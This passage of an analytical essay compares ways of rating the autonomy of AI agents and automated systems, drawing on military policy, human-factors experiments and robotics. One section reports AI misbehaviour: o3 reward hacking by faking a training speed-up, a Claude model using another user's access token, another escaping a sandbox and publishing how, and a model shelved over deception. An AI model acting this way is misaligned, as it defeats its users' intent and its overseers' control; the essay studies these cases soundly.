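A cost-cutting agent has the fixed goal of getting the charge for test servers below $5,000. It has an administrator's account and may take any steps without asking. An advisory agent can only read the billing records and send one memo a week. It may choose any subject for the memo, and can write about reliability or energy use instead of costs if it thinks those matter more.

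By Luck and d'Inverno's definition, the adviser is autonomous if it chooses its subjects based on its own motivations, and the cost cutter isn't autonomous at all. If autonomy means independence from other people's decisions, the cost cutter probably has more, since it changes the company's systems alone while the adviser has to persuade somebody to act. Neither agent ranks higher on every dimension, because the cost cutter has wider action scope and permissions while the adviser has more goal latitude.

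A rule can still force them into an order, for instance by ranking agents by goal latitude first and using freedom of method only to break ties. With four ratings for each, this orders all 16 combinations. But any agent that may fill in the details of a goal then ranks above every agent that follows exact instructions, however much power the second one has. A company that assigned its reviewers by this ranking would watch the memo-writing agent more closely than the agent with the administrator's account. Ranking by freedom of method first has the opposite problem, because goal latitude then matters only between agents with equal freedom of method.

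Which agent is harder to oversee depends on whether the overseer is trying to judge its results or contain its actions. The cost cutter is easier to judge, because the charge for test servers is either below $5,000 or not. It is much harder to contain, because it could delete a database that the customers' website also uses and still meet the target. The adviser is easy to contain, since a person can read every memo before anyone acts on it, though a persuasive memo could still lead people to make the same bad cut themselves. It is harder to judge because there is no agreed result to measure it against. For most companies the cost cutter is probably the more urgent worry, because its mistakes take effect before anyone reads about them.

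Freedom to choose goals and freedom to choose methods affect each other. An adviser that can choose its own goals but can only write memos has little ability to pursue them. A fixed goal constrains an agent less when it has more tools, because it can pursue more subgoals on the way. This gives defenders of a single scale some reason to expect the two freedoms to increase together, although neither guarantees the other.

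### Agents that go beyond the assigned task

So far, goal latitude has meant the latitude a person grants, but agents sometimes take more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described one form of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one of its tests, OpenAI's o3 model had to speed up a script for training a language model without changing what the script did. o3 wrote a script that skipped the training and copied the finished model that the graders were using for comparison, adding small random changes so that the copy wouldn't look too similar.

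METR found that o3 cheated in this way in about 30% of 128 runs on a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 0.7% of 1,087 runs on a broader set of tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. The higher rate is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, where there is often no scoring code to exploit.

The result could be described as a choice of method, in which o3 kept the goal of faster training but used a forbidden method, or as a choice of goal, in which it replaced that goal with getting a high score. A simple misunderstanding seems unlikely, because when METR asked o3 after it had cheated whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

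Other cases are plainly about methods. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the company's testing of the model, describes an employee who asked the model to tag a colleague on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the employee to log in, it searched for an access token and used one it had identified as another user's. The model kept the employee's goal but exceeded its permissions in pursuing it.

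The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a case closer to excessive helpfulness. In a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of how it had escaped on several obscure but public websites. A rule about fixed goals wouldn't have caught this, because the model achieved the assigned goal before going further.

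These concerns also led OpenAI to shelve the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The latter could mean using tools the agent wasn't supposed to use or pursuing something nobody requested. Tighter access controls would help with the first problem, but an agent can pursue the wrong aim with tools it is allowed to use.

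The two incidents in Anthropic's system cards show that a level can accurately describe a product's design and still understate what the agent does, though single incidents don't establish how often agents overstep. Feng and colleagues treat a level as a design decision, so it records how much latitude the agent was given. To find out how much latitude the agent took, an inspector would have to compare the request with the agent's logs.

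### Do present agents have final goals of their own?

None of these cases clearly involves an agent choosing a new ultimate purpose. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine autonomy because they operate strictly within pre-programmed objectives. A defender of a single scale can build on this by arguing that if people supply every final goal, everything an agent chooses is a means to an end somebody else set. Choosing subgoals would then just be choosing broader methods, and the two would differ only in degree.

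According to a well-known argument, this will remain true of much more capable systems. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) calls this the finality argument and rejects it. The argument is that a rational agent has a final goal and judges every possible action by how well it serves that goal. Changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so a rational agent will never choose to change its final goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a commentary on Totschnig's paper, notes that some people conclude that a friendly AI requires a way to specify friendliness in the goal itself.

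Totschnig first replies that an agent has to interpret its goal in light of what it believes about the world. In his example, philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the universe into paper clips would have to decide whether an object of the right shape still counts as a paper clip once all the paper and all the people are gone. Technical definitions don't remove the difficulty, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone given a goal today that mentioned phlogiston, which chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide what the goal's author would have wanted. Totschnig counts this sort of reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes, even if the wording of the goal never changes.

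Totschnig's second reply is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only because of some value behind it, and would adopt only goals it considered valid. This argument seems weaker than the first, though Totschnig calls it incontrovertible. An AI could continue to pursue a goal while fully understanding that people find it pointless. To rule that out, Totschnig needs the further claim that recognising a value moves an agent to act on it, which defenders of the finality argument would deny.

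Totschnig concedes that the argument doesn't apply to the systems of his day, because their understanding of the world covered one domain and stayed fixed while they ran. A self-driving car couldn't learn anything that would change how it interpreted "drive safely". Agents built on language models fit this description less well. They draw on knowledge from many fields to interpret a request, and what they read during a task can change their interpretation. The cloud agent that takes "reduce our bill" to mean "reduce our cost per customer" is doing a modest version of what he describes, without changing its ultimate purpose.

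So the reply that the distinction is one of degree is largely right about present agents. It supports an ordinal scale for goal latitude, with the four versions of the cloud request as its ranks. But it doesn't justify putting goals and methods on the same scale, because the cost cutter and the adviser still can't be ranked against each other, even if people supplied the final goals of both.

It also matters whose goals the agent follows. Castelfranchi's point that autonomy is always autonomy from someone helps with the o3 case. The user never asked for a high score by any means, and o3 probably didn't choose that aim freely either. A likely source is training that rewarded high scores. If so, o3 acted independently of its user while following a tendency its developer had given it, perhaps unintentionally. So even when people set an agent's final goals, its user may have no protection.

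## Why did US defence advisers reject levels of autonomy?

By the early 2010s, the US armed forces had spent considerable time and money defining levels of autonomy for drones and ground robots. In July 2012, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* recommended that the Department of Defense stop defining them. The board gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, which the department is free to ignore.

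Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory led the study. The ten other members included retired senior officers, people from defence companies such as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, and academics, among them David Woods, an ergonomics professor at Ohio State University.

The members' terms of reference were to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and they complained that the services were neglecting features that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing. They heard from the services, research laboratories and manufacturers, and reviewed many of the department-funded studies of levels of autonomy. They decided that these studies did little to help designers and recommended that the department abandon the levels.

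### The board's reasons

The board traced most of the military's scales to popular versions of Sheridan's early work. In its view, Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment. The services had turned this into a development plan in which each higher level was the next thing to build.

A plan of that kind focuses on what the computer must do at each level, and it can leave out the displays and controls that people need to follow and correct the computer's work. The board argued that this leads to brittle designs, which work in expected conditions but fail in others, and that the services then need extra people to fill the gaps. For example, the services had expected to run 20 continuous drone patrols but came to want 85, and it was not uncommon for one patrol to need 170 people.

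The jump in demand explains at least part of why an uncrewed aircraft needed so many people. The figures also don't show that programmes planned without levels of autonomy needed fewer. Experiments on operators would be better evidence of how people cope with more automation.

The board also objected that levels suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. A drone might, for example, take off by itself, follow a route a person drew, and then circle under a person's direct control when something unexpected appears.

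The drone can also be at several levels at once, because designers allocate its functions separately. The autopilot may hold the course while one person steers the camera and another decides whether the truck on the screen is a target.

Finally, the board thought that describing autonomy in levels feeds fears of machines that nobody controls. It held that people supervise every system to some degree, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines."

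The board's language wasn't entirely consistent. It called autonomy a continuum, running from complete human control to the delegation of many functions under high-level supervision, but it also said that a system can be at several levels at once. A single continuum would put each system at one point, so the two claims are compatible only if each function has its own continuum.

### One mission from three views

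The board proposed that reviewers examine each design from three views instead of using levels. The cognitive echelon view covers who in the chain of command makes each decision and how much a computer helps. The timeline view covers how that division of work changes during a mission. The trade space view covers the drawbacks an autonomous feature creates elsewhere in the system.

The table combines the echelon and timeline views for a hypothetical drone that has to watch a road overnight. The kinds of function come from the board's list, but the division of work is invented.

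| Phase | Pilot and sensor operator | Team leader | Mission commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Software handles take-off while the pilot watches | Software drafts a route and the leader edits it | The commander sets the task and the limits on what software may decide |
| Watching the road | The autopilot flies the route while the operator steers the camera | Software warns that bad weather has made the plan obsolete, and the leader picks a new one | The commander decides whether to send a second drone |
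| Return | Software flies the drone home and lands it | Software sorts the video and the leader checks the result | The commander decides what to do with the findings |

A single autonomy level for this drone would have to cover both a landing that needs no pilot and a camera that needs constant steering. The table lists them separately, so a designer can see which jobs still take up people's time.

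For the trade space view, the board listed five balances that a design has to strike:

- the best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones
- following a plan efficiently against checking that it still fits
- central against distributed control
- close-up against wide views
- short-term against long-term goals

Its examples came from the Predator drone, whose extra data required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. In the road mission, a drone that films more of the road could similarly create more work than it saves.

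This framework suits designers and the officials who review their plans. It is much less useful to someone who has fifty systems and wants to know which to inspect first, because it doesn't rank them.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) appeared the year after the report. The first myth it lists is that autonomy has one dimension, and the second is that levels of autonomy are useful. It says the task force unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems. Woods, one of the article's four authors, sat on the task force, so the article extends the board's case but doesn't independently confirm it.

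They separate two everyday meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when someone is capable of living independently. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. A machine can have much of one and little of the other, which gives four regions:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine act freely in situations it can't handle | Not well understood: the machine is capable and free to act, but people can't tell what it is doing or why |
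| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do most of the work | Under-reliance: the machine could do the work, but people don't let it |

Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers had advanced autonomous capabilities, but a failure would have been very costly and NASA didn't fully trust the software, so a large team of engineers managed them closely. Calling this under-reliance may be unfair to NASA. Nobody could repair a rover on Mars, so caution could have been right even if the software usually worked.

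The same regions apply to coding agents. An agent that fixes bugs reliably but has to ask before every command is in the under-reliance region, while one that often breaks things but works all night with an administrator's account is in the over-trust region. Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to increase self-sufficiency and self-directedness together, but add that a highly capable machine must also let people see what it is doing and redirect it.

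A defender of single scales could reasonably reply that self-sufficiency is close to what Feng and colleagues call capability, which they deliberately keep out of their levels. If autonomy means only self-directedness, then only one of the figure's two dimensions measures autonomy. This reply preserves the single scale but makes it less useful for judging safety. The reliable agent and the unreliable one could both work all night at the same level, but only the unreliable one would be over-trusted.

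Goals are also hard to place in the figure. Bradshaw and colleagues link self-sufficiency to Luck and colleagues' view of autonomy, but the freedom to choose goals seems closer to self-directedness, since choosing a goal doesn't make an agent able to achieve it alone.

### Are levels really ordinal?

Bradshaw and colleagues also claim that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", partly because people can't always tell which of two actions belongs higher on the scale. They don't give an example, but the coding agent that waits for approval and the calculator agent that nobody watches show the same problem, since each ranks above the other on one of two ladders.

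The advisers also rejected levels of autonomy because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at the same time. This is a problem only for scales that combine the two.

Several of the other objections are about how the military used levels, and a better scale could avoid them.

| Objection | Does it count against every single scale? |
|---|---|
| Levels direct attention to the machine | No. A scale can rank the user's role, as Feng and colleagues' does |
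| Levels make poor development milestones and give designers little guidance | No. A scale can describe finished systems without telling anyone what to build next |
| Levels suggest that a system stays the same for a whole mission | No. Reviewers can assign a new level for each phase |
| Levels cut a continuum into steps | Yes, but this does little harm. Clothing sizes do the same |
| A system can be at several levels at once | Yes, if the level is meant to describe the whole system |
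| High self-directedness can go with low self-sufficiency | Only if the scale is meant to cover both |

The objection about separate functions is the most damaging, because better wording won't remove it. A coding agent may edit files freely, ask before installing software, and be unable to publish anything. Each function can have its own level, but giving the whole agent a level requires a rule for combining these levels, and choosing that rule means judging which functions matter.

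### How US policy sorts weapons

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes three dimensions of autonomy.

The command-and-control relationship describes what the person can do. A person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for input, "on the loop" if it carries on unless the person intervenes, and "out of the loop" if the person can't intervene. Machines range in complexity from a tripwire to a robot that teaches itself to walk. The type of decision describes the task the machine performs on its own.

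They compare a landmine with a toaster to show why the task matters. Both use simple mechanical switches and leave people out of the loop once activated, but their risks are radically different. They conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car, for instance, may choose how to drive but not where to go.

Scharre and Horowitz describe the three dimensions as independent spectrums, but only one is clearly an ordinal scale. A human can be in, on or out of the loop, which gives three ranks. Complexity gives a rough order, though they admit that its categories have no clear boundaries. The type of decision doesn't obviously give an order, because browning bread and detonating a mine differ in kind rather than amount. Someone could rank tasks by the harm they might do, but that would measure risk rather than autonomy.

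Scharre had also led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued it in November 2012, four months after the board's report, and updated it in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

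This definition draws a single line based on one function, the selection and engagement of targets, so it is neither a ladder nor a profile. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person selects every target. With some exceptions, senior officials review weapons that cross the line, and Breaking Defense describes a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions that officials must work through. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders and operators must use both kinds of weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war.

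Such a line is easier to apply than a ten-level scale, and it directs attention to the decision that worries people most. But it doesn't distinguish between weapons on the same side of it. A weapon that may attack only radar stations in a small area for ten minutes counts as autonomous, and so does one that may search a whole region for a day.

A weapon's category can also depend on policy instead of hardware. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could run fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of policy. An order can therefore reclassify a weapon that hasn't been modified.

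The line may change, because President Trump ordered the department in June 2026 to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

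### The return of levels

The department acknowledged the board's framework, but there is little sign that it replaced other ways of sorting autonomy. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeated the advice to embrace the three views. It then divided the department's autonomy research, which had a 2015 budget of $149 million, into four technical areas: machine perception and reasoning, interaction with people, teams of machines, and testing. This doesn't prove that the department ignored the advice, because a research budget doesn't have to follow a framework meant for reviewing designs.

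The board used other categories in its next study of autonomy. Defense Science Board (2016) describes autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity within specific boundaries. It sorts the underlying technologies by whether they help a system sense, think and decide, act, or work in a team. It also distinguishes automated systems, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which can choose among courses of action. In the Air Force, *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) includes a modified taxonomy of automation alongside three kinds of flexibility (task, peer and cognitive).

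Numbered levels returned openly in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, a paper from the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank. In it, Penney, Olsen and Deptula propose a scale from 1 to 5 for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones. Deptula, a retired Air Force general, had briefed the 2012 task force. The paper argues that pilots and engineers mean different things by autonomy, and that this confusion can delay development, break acquisition programmes and make pilots distrust the resulting aircraft. It also found existing scales unsuitable, including ALFUS, an index of autonomy levels for all kinds of unmanned systems.

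However, they give an aircraft four separate levels, one each for flying, navigating, carrying out the mission, and working with other aircraft. Their example is a "missile truck", an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons for a human flight lead. It needs at least level 3 for flying, because nobody will control it directly between take-off and landing. Level 1 could be enough for the mission, since the flight lead chooses the weapon, the moment and the target. The aircraft needs at least level 2 to exchange data with the flight lead.

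The example also supports one of the board's complaints. Penney and colleagues say that, for navigation, a level 4 system may be faster to develop and train than a level 3 one. If so, even a scale designed for engineers doesn't rank systems by how hard they are to build, and a programme that treated level 3 as a step towards level 4 could waste years.

The case for a shared shorthand is still strong. An official buying an aircraft has to state what it must do on its own, and a commander has to know what to expect from it without reading the design documents. The board's three views and five balances are too complicated for either purpose. The board also complained that competing definitions had confused developers, buyers, operators and commanders, but this confusion is as much a reason to agree on one scale as to abandon them all.

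Buyers and commanders need a short description, but it doesn't have to be a single number. Four ratings fit on one line of a contract. A commander could see from them that the missile truck can fly itself but can't choose a target, which an overall "level 3" would hide. Because the missile truck is imaginary, it illustrates how pilots and engineers might use the ratings but is not evidence that programmes using them turn out better. The board's case against levels has a similar gap, since its examples of brittle and overstaffed systems had no comparison group.

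## Do higher levels predict how people and machines perform together?

Human factors researchers study how people work with machines, and many of their experiments have the comparison groups that the defence advisers lacked. In a typical experiment, people do the same task with different amounts of automation, and at some point the automation fails. If a level captures something real about a system, moving up a level should change the results predictably.

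Higher levels often predict how people and machines perform together in laboratory tasks, where most participants are students. The pattern largely disappears among professionals in realistic simulators, but there are few such studies, and researchers disagree about whether they were good tests.

### Four stages in place of one ladder

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels mainly describe who makes a decision. For example, at one level the computer offers options, and at a higher one it picks an option and acts unless the person vetoes it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation, to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far.

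| Stage | Software in a hospital | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Alerts staff to abnormal symptoms | Collects error messages |
| Information analysis | Combines the symptoms into a diagnosis | Works out what caused the fault |
| Action selection | Recommends a treatment | Chooses a fix |
| Action implementation | Gives the drug through a pump | Edits the code |

The levels can differ between stages. A hospital could let software make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to a doctor, or let a doctor's diagnosis trigger a treatment that software chooses. Each system therefore has a profile of four ratings, and some pairs of systems can't be ranked against each other.

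### How 18 experiments ranked automation

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. To do so, they had to turn the four stages back into a single order, which they called the degree of automation. All else being equal, a system ranked higher if it had a higher level of automation within a stage, automated a later stage, or both.

These rules can't rank a system with a lot of automation at an early stage against one with a little at a late stage. Ranking them would take an interval or ratio scale, and Onnasch and her co-authors doubted that anyone could build one. The 18 experiments didn't need one, because they only compared conditions in which one plainly had more automation than another.

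The meta-analysis can therefore show whether adding automation to a system has consistent effects, but not that all systems belong on one scale. The experiments left out comparisons between different kinds of systems, such as a payments agent and a research agent, that a company might want to rank.

For each experiment, Onnasch and her co-authors calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which are about equal. Of the three pairs of conditions, two follow the expected order and one is a tie. The version of the formula that allows for ties gives

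τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

Tau measures how consistently the results follow the order of the levels, but not how much automation matters. It is the same whether people did 5% or 50% better, as long as the difference was statistically significant.

The next table gives the averages across experiments. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what the system is doing and what is happening around it.

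| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Main task after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that higher trees fall harder. The benefit in routine work is the best-supported result. Even with one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, the effect on workload just misses the usual 5% significance threshold and the effect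 on situation awareness barely passes it.

### From analysing information to choosing actions

The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that crossed the boundary from automation that analyses information to automation that helps choose actions. Among these, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure appears to come from only two experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

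Other researchers found a similar result in a weapons task, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014). A computer either did the whole job or only located and identified the target, leaving the pilot to release the weapon. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task when the pilot kept that last decision. They also tracked more accurately with either kind of automation than with none.

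Onnasch and her co-authors found no optimum at medium levels of automation, which some earlier researchers had recommended as the best compromise. Each increase in automation seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever people must be able to recover from a failure. To follow that advice, a designer needs to know which stages are automated, because a level number doesn't show which step up the scale moves automation into choosing and carrying out actions.

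### Few professionals and few effects

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether any of this applies outside the laboratory. In their experience, from about twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial control, models of this kind had seldom predicted the results. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Their table lists those four alongside an experiment of their own.

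| Participants | Setting | Correlations equal to zero | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, not experts in the task | Commercial simulator | 2 of 3 | Routine performance fell (−0.82) |
| Active-duty military personnel | Laboratory simulator with futuristic scenarios | 2 of 2 | None |
| Air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity simulator | 6 of 6 | None |
| Airline pilots | Full simulator | 0 of 1 | Routine performance rose (+1) |
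| Licensed nuclear plant operators | Full simulator | 2 of 3 | Situation awareness rose (+1) |

Twelve of the 15 correlations are zero. Of the other three, only the airline pilots' result is in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts.

The ranking method treats any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie, so a zero in this table doesn't mean that people did equally well. Small experiments often miss real differences, and the first study had six participants, while the second had three for each level of automation. In the air traffic study, controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14), so it became a zero. The table shows that there is little good evidence about professionals, but it doesn't show that automation has no effect on them.

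### A stuck valve in a nuclear plant

Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), is the most realistic direct test. Eight licensed crews worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Each crew used a computerised system for following operating procedures at four degrees of automation, starting with manual. In every scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to stop the loss of coolant.

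More automation didn't significantly change the crews' workload or how well they handled the failure. Situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of their variation. This is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. The failure was in a valve rather than the procedure system, so a more automated assistant could well help a crew deal with it. The experiment had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. In the awareness test, operators had to say which readings were important, whereas a crew in trouble needs to know whether a particular valve is open. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

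In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept to their conclusion. They had repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios, which raised its statistical power to 94%, and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. This largely answers the objection about sample size but does less to answer the one about the valve, because more scenarios of the same kind don't show what crews do when the procedure system itself goes wrong.

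Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open. Earlier findings on cars are also mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. In some studies, partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while in others the workload was about the same as in manual driving.

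### Why airlines dropped rigid levels

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by a working group on flight deck automation. The report describes several airlines that wrote policies with strict definitions of automation levels. After trying the policies in training and in service, the airlines decided that the definitions "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist."

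Pilots can switch the parts of an autoflight system on and off independently. A pilot can steer by hand while the autothrottle controls the engines, or set engine power by hand while the autopilot steers. Neither arrangement is a higher level of automation than the other. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

This is stronger evidence than a theoretical objection, because the airlines had adopted levels and had a reason to make them work. But it doesn't show that pilots flew more safely without the levels.

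Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked the engineers present whether any of them found levels of automation useful, and none said yes. This is weak evidence, but it fits the defence board's complaint that levels give designers little guidance.

### Kaber's defence and Miller's reply

David Kaber, a psychologist and engineer who worked on four of the 18 experiments, has made the best-known recent case for levels. He accepts that the findings are inconsistent. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he defends levels as convenient and as the best that human factors researchers can offer designers until someone finds a replacement. He also cites SAE's driving levels as a sign that engineers find such schemes useful.

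In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber proposes to remedy this with more detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level, which designers could then build into finer frameworks. He tried this on the driving scale, and EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that his version of Level 3 gives the person more to do than SAE's, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system.

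Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that detail will help if the underlying concept is faulty, and they don't think researchers should keep a poor model just because they have no replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, is closer to Kaber's view. He argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could address some of the concerns about using it in design. Sheridan, who helped invent the levels, was less hopeful and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error."

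Designers probably need a replacement less than Kaber suggests. They can choose between two versions of a product by building both and watching people use them, which doesn't require a general theory of levels.

Miller, in another reply to Kaber, objected that the ways people and automation can share work vary continuously along many dimensions, while a scheme of levels divides them into blocks and treats everything inside a block as the same. His example was an email filter that might delete obvious spam without asking, move doubtful messages to a folder for the user to check, and leave everything else alone. Any single level would misdescribe part of what the filter does. Miller thought the problem remained even if each stage of each component had its own level.

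Miller argued that leaving out detail is useful when the detail hides the relationships that explain the results, but that researchers don't yet know enough about people and automation to say which details those are. They would need Kaber's better models before they could draw up good levels, but they usually start with the levels. The meta-analysis gives him some support, because the boundary between analysis and action emerged only when the experiments were later grouped by stage.

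### Rating robots

Robotics researchers have had much the same argument. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) proposed separately rating how far a robot senses, plans and acts for itself in a particular task, then using those ratings to place it at a single level on a ten-level scale from manual control to full autonomy.

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* counts this scale among the influential ones that reduce autonomy to how much people are involved in running the robot, and it proposes six forms of autonomy instead. It argues partly that different meanings of autonomy give different explanations of the same experiment. People might hesitate to approach a robot because they have less control over it, or because it seems threateningly intelligent. A researcher who records only "high autonomy" can't tell these explanations apart.

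Researchers who separate the dimensions often still want a short label. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on robots in health care, recommends reporting four linked dimensions so that a single label doesn't hide important differences. It still sorts autonomy into the categories low, assistant, task-based and high.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of the 18 experiments involved a language-model agent, since they all predate such systems. Records of how people use Claude Code and Codex don't replace experiments with these agents, because users chose their own settings and nobody made the agents fail on purpose.

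The most useful lesson is probably to test failures separately from routine work. If a company measures only how quickly its programmers finish with an agent's help, more automation will tend to look better. To measure the other side of the trade-off, it could plant a mistake in the agent's work and time how long people take to find and repair it. The mistake has to be the agent's own. An agent that helps an engineer restart a crashed website is helping with a failure elsewhere, like the procedure system in the nuclear plant, and a good result there is little evidence of what happens when the agent deletes the wrong database.

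The experiments are also a reason to compare versions of one agent that differ in a single setting. It would be clear which version is more automated, and the results could show whether the setting matters. On Feng and colleagues' ladder, the step to test might be the one from collaborator to consultant, where the agent takes over most of the planning. This is a guess based on the boundary between analysis and action, not a finding about agents.

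The sizes of the correlations don't carry over to AI agents. Plant operators and pilots watch a process as it happens and may have minutes or seconds to take over, while a programmer may not look at an agent's work until the next morning. The experiments also assumed that the person could do the task unaided after a "return to manual". Someone who can't program can't take over from a coding agent, however well they understand what it's doing. Unlike a pilot, though, a programmer can often go back by restoring yesterday's version of the code.

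Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing people more of what automation was doing helped when it controlled individual plant components. They couldn't repeat the result with automation that carried out whole procedures, and they warn designers against assuming that transparency will also help with automation that works more like an agent.

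## What is lost when several dimensions become one number?

A company with a mixed set of agents can't choose only the easy comparisons, as researchers could in the 18 automation experiments. It may have to rank a payments agent against a coding assistant, and if it has rated both on five dimensions, it needs a rule for combining each agent's five ratings into one.

Any complete, consistent ranking of a finite list of agents can easily be turned into numbers. A ranking is complete if, for any two agents, one ranks higher or they tie. It is consistent if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A ranks at least as high as C. Giving each agent a number equal to how many agents rank below it reproduces the ranking, including ties. This works even if the agents are ranked by the length of their names. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can defend a particular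 complete ranking, and for what purpose.

### How many pairs need a judgement

If one agent dominates a second, it also dominates every agent the second dominates, so dominance never forms a cycle. But it leaves many pairs of agents unranked, so it is only a partial order.

Five dimensions with four ratings each give 1,024 possible profiles, or 523,776 pairs of profiles. One profile dominates the other in 98,976 of those pairs (10⁵ − 1,024). This is the 19% calculated earlier for two agents with random ratings. A complete ranking needs a further rule to order the other 424,800 pairs or declare them tied.

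The share rises if the dimensions tend to rise together, and a simple model gives an idea of how fast. Give each agent a general rating from 0 to 3 at random. Each of its five ratings copies the general one with probability s and is otherwise random, so any two of them have a correlation of r = s². If the first agent's general rating minus the second's is d, the chance that the first is at least as high on a given dimension is

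p = r·1(d ≥ 0) + s(1 − s)(5 + d)/4 + (1 − s)²·10/16,

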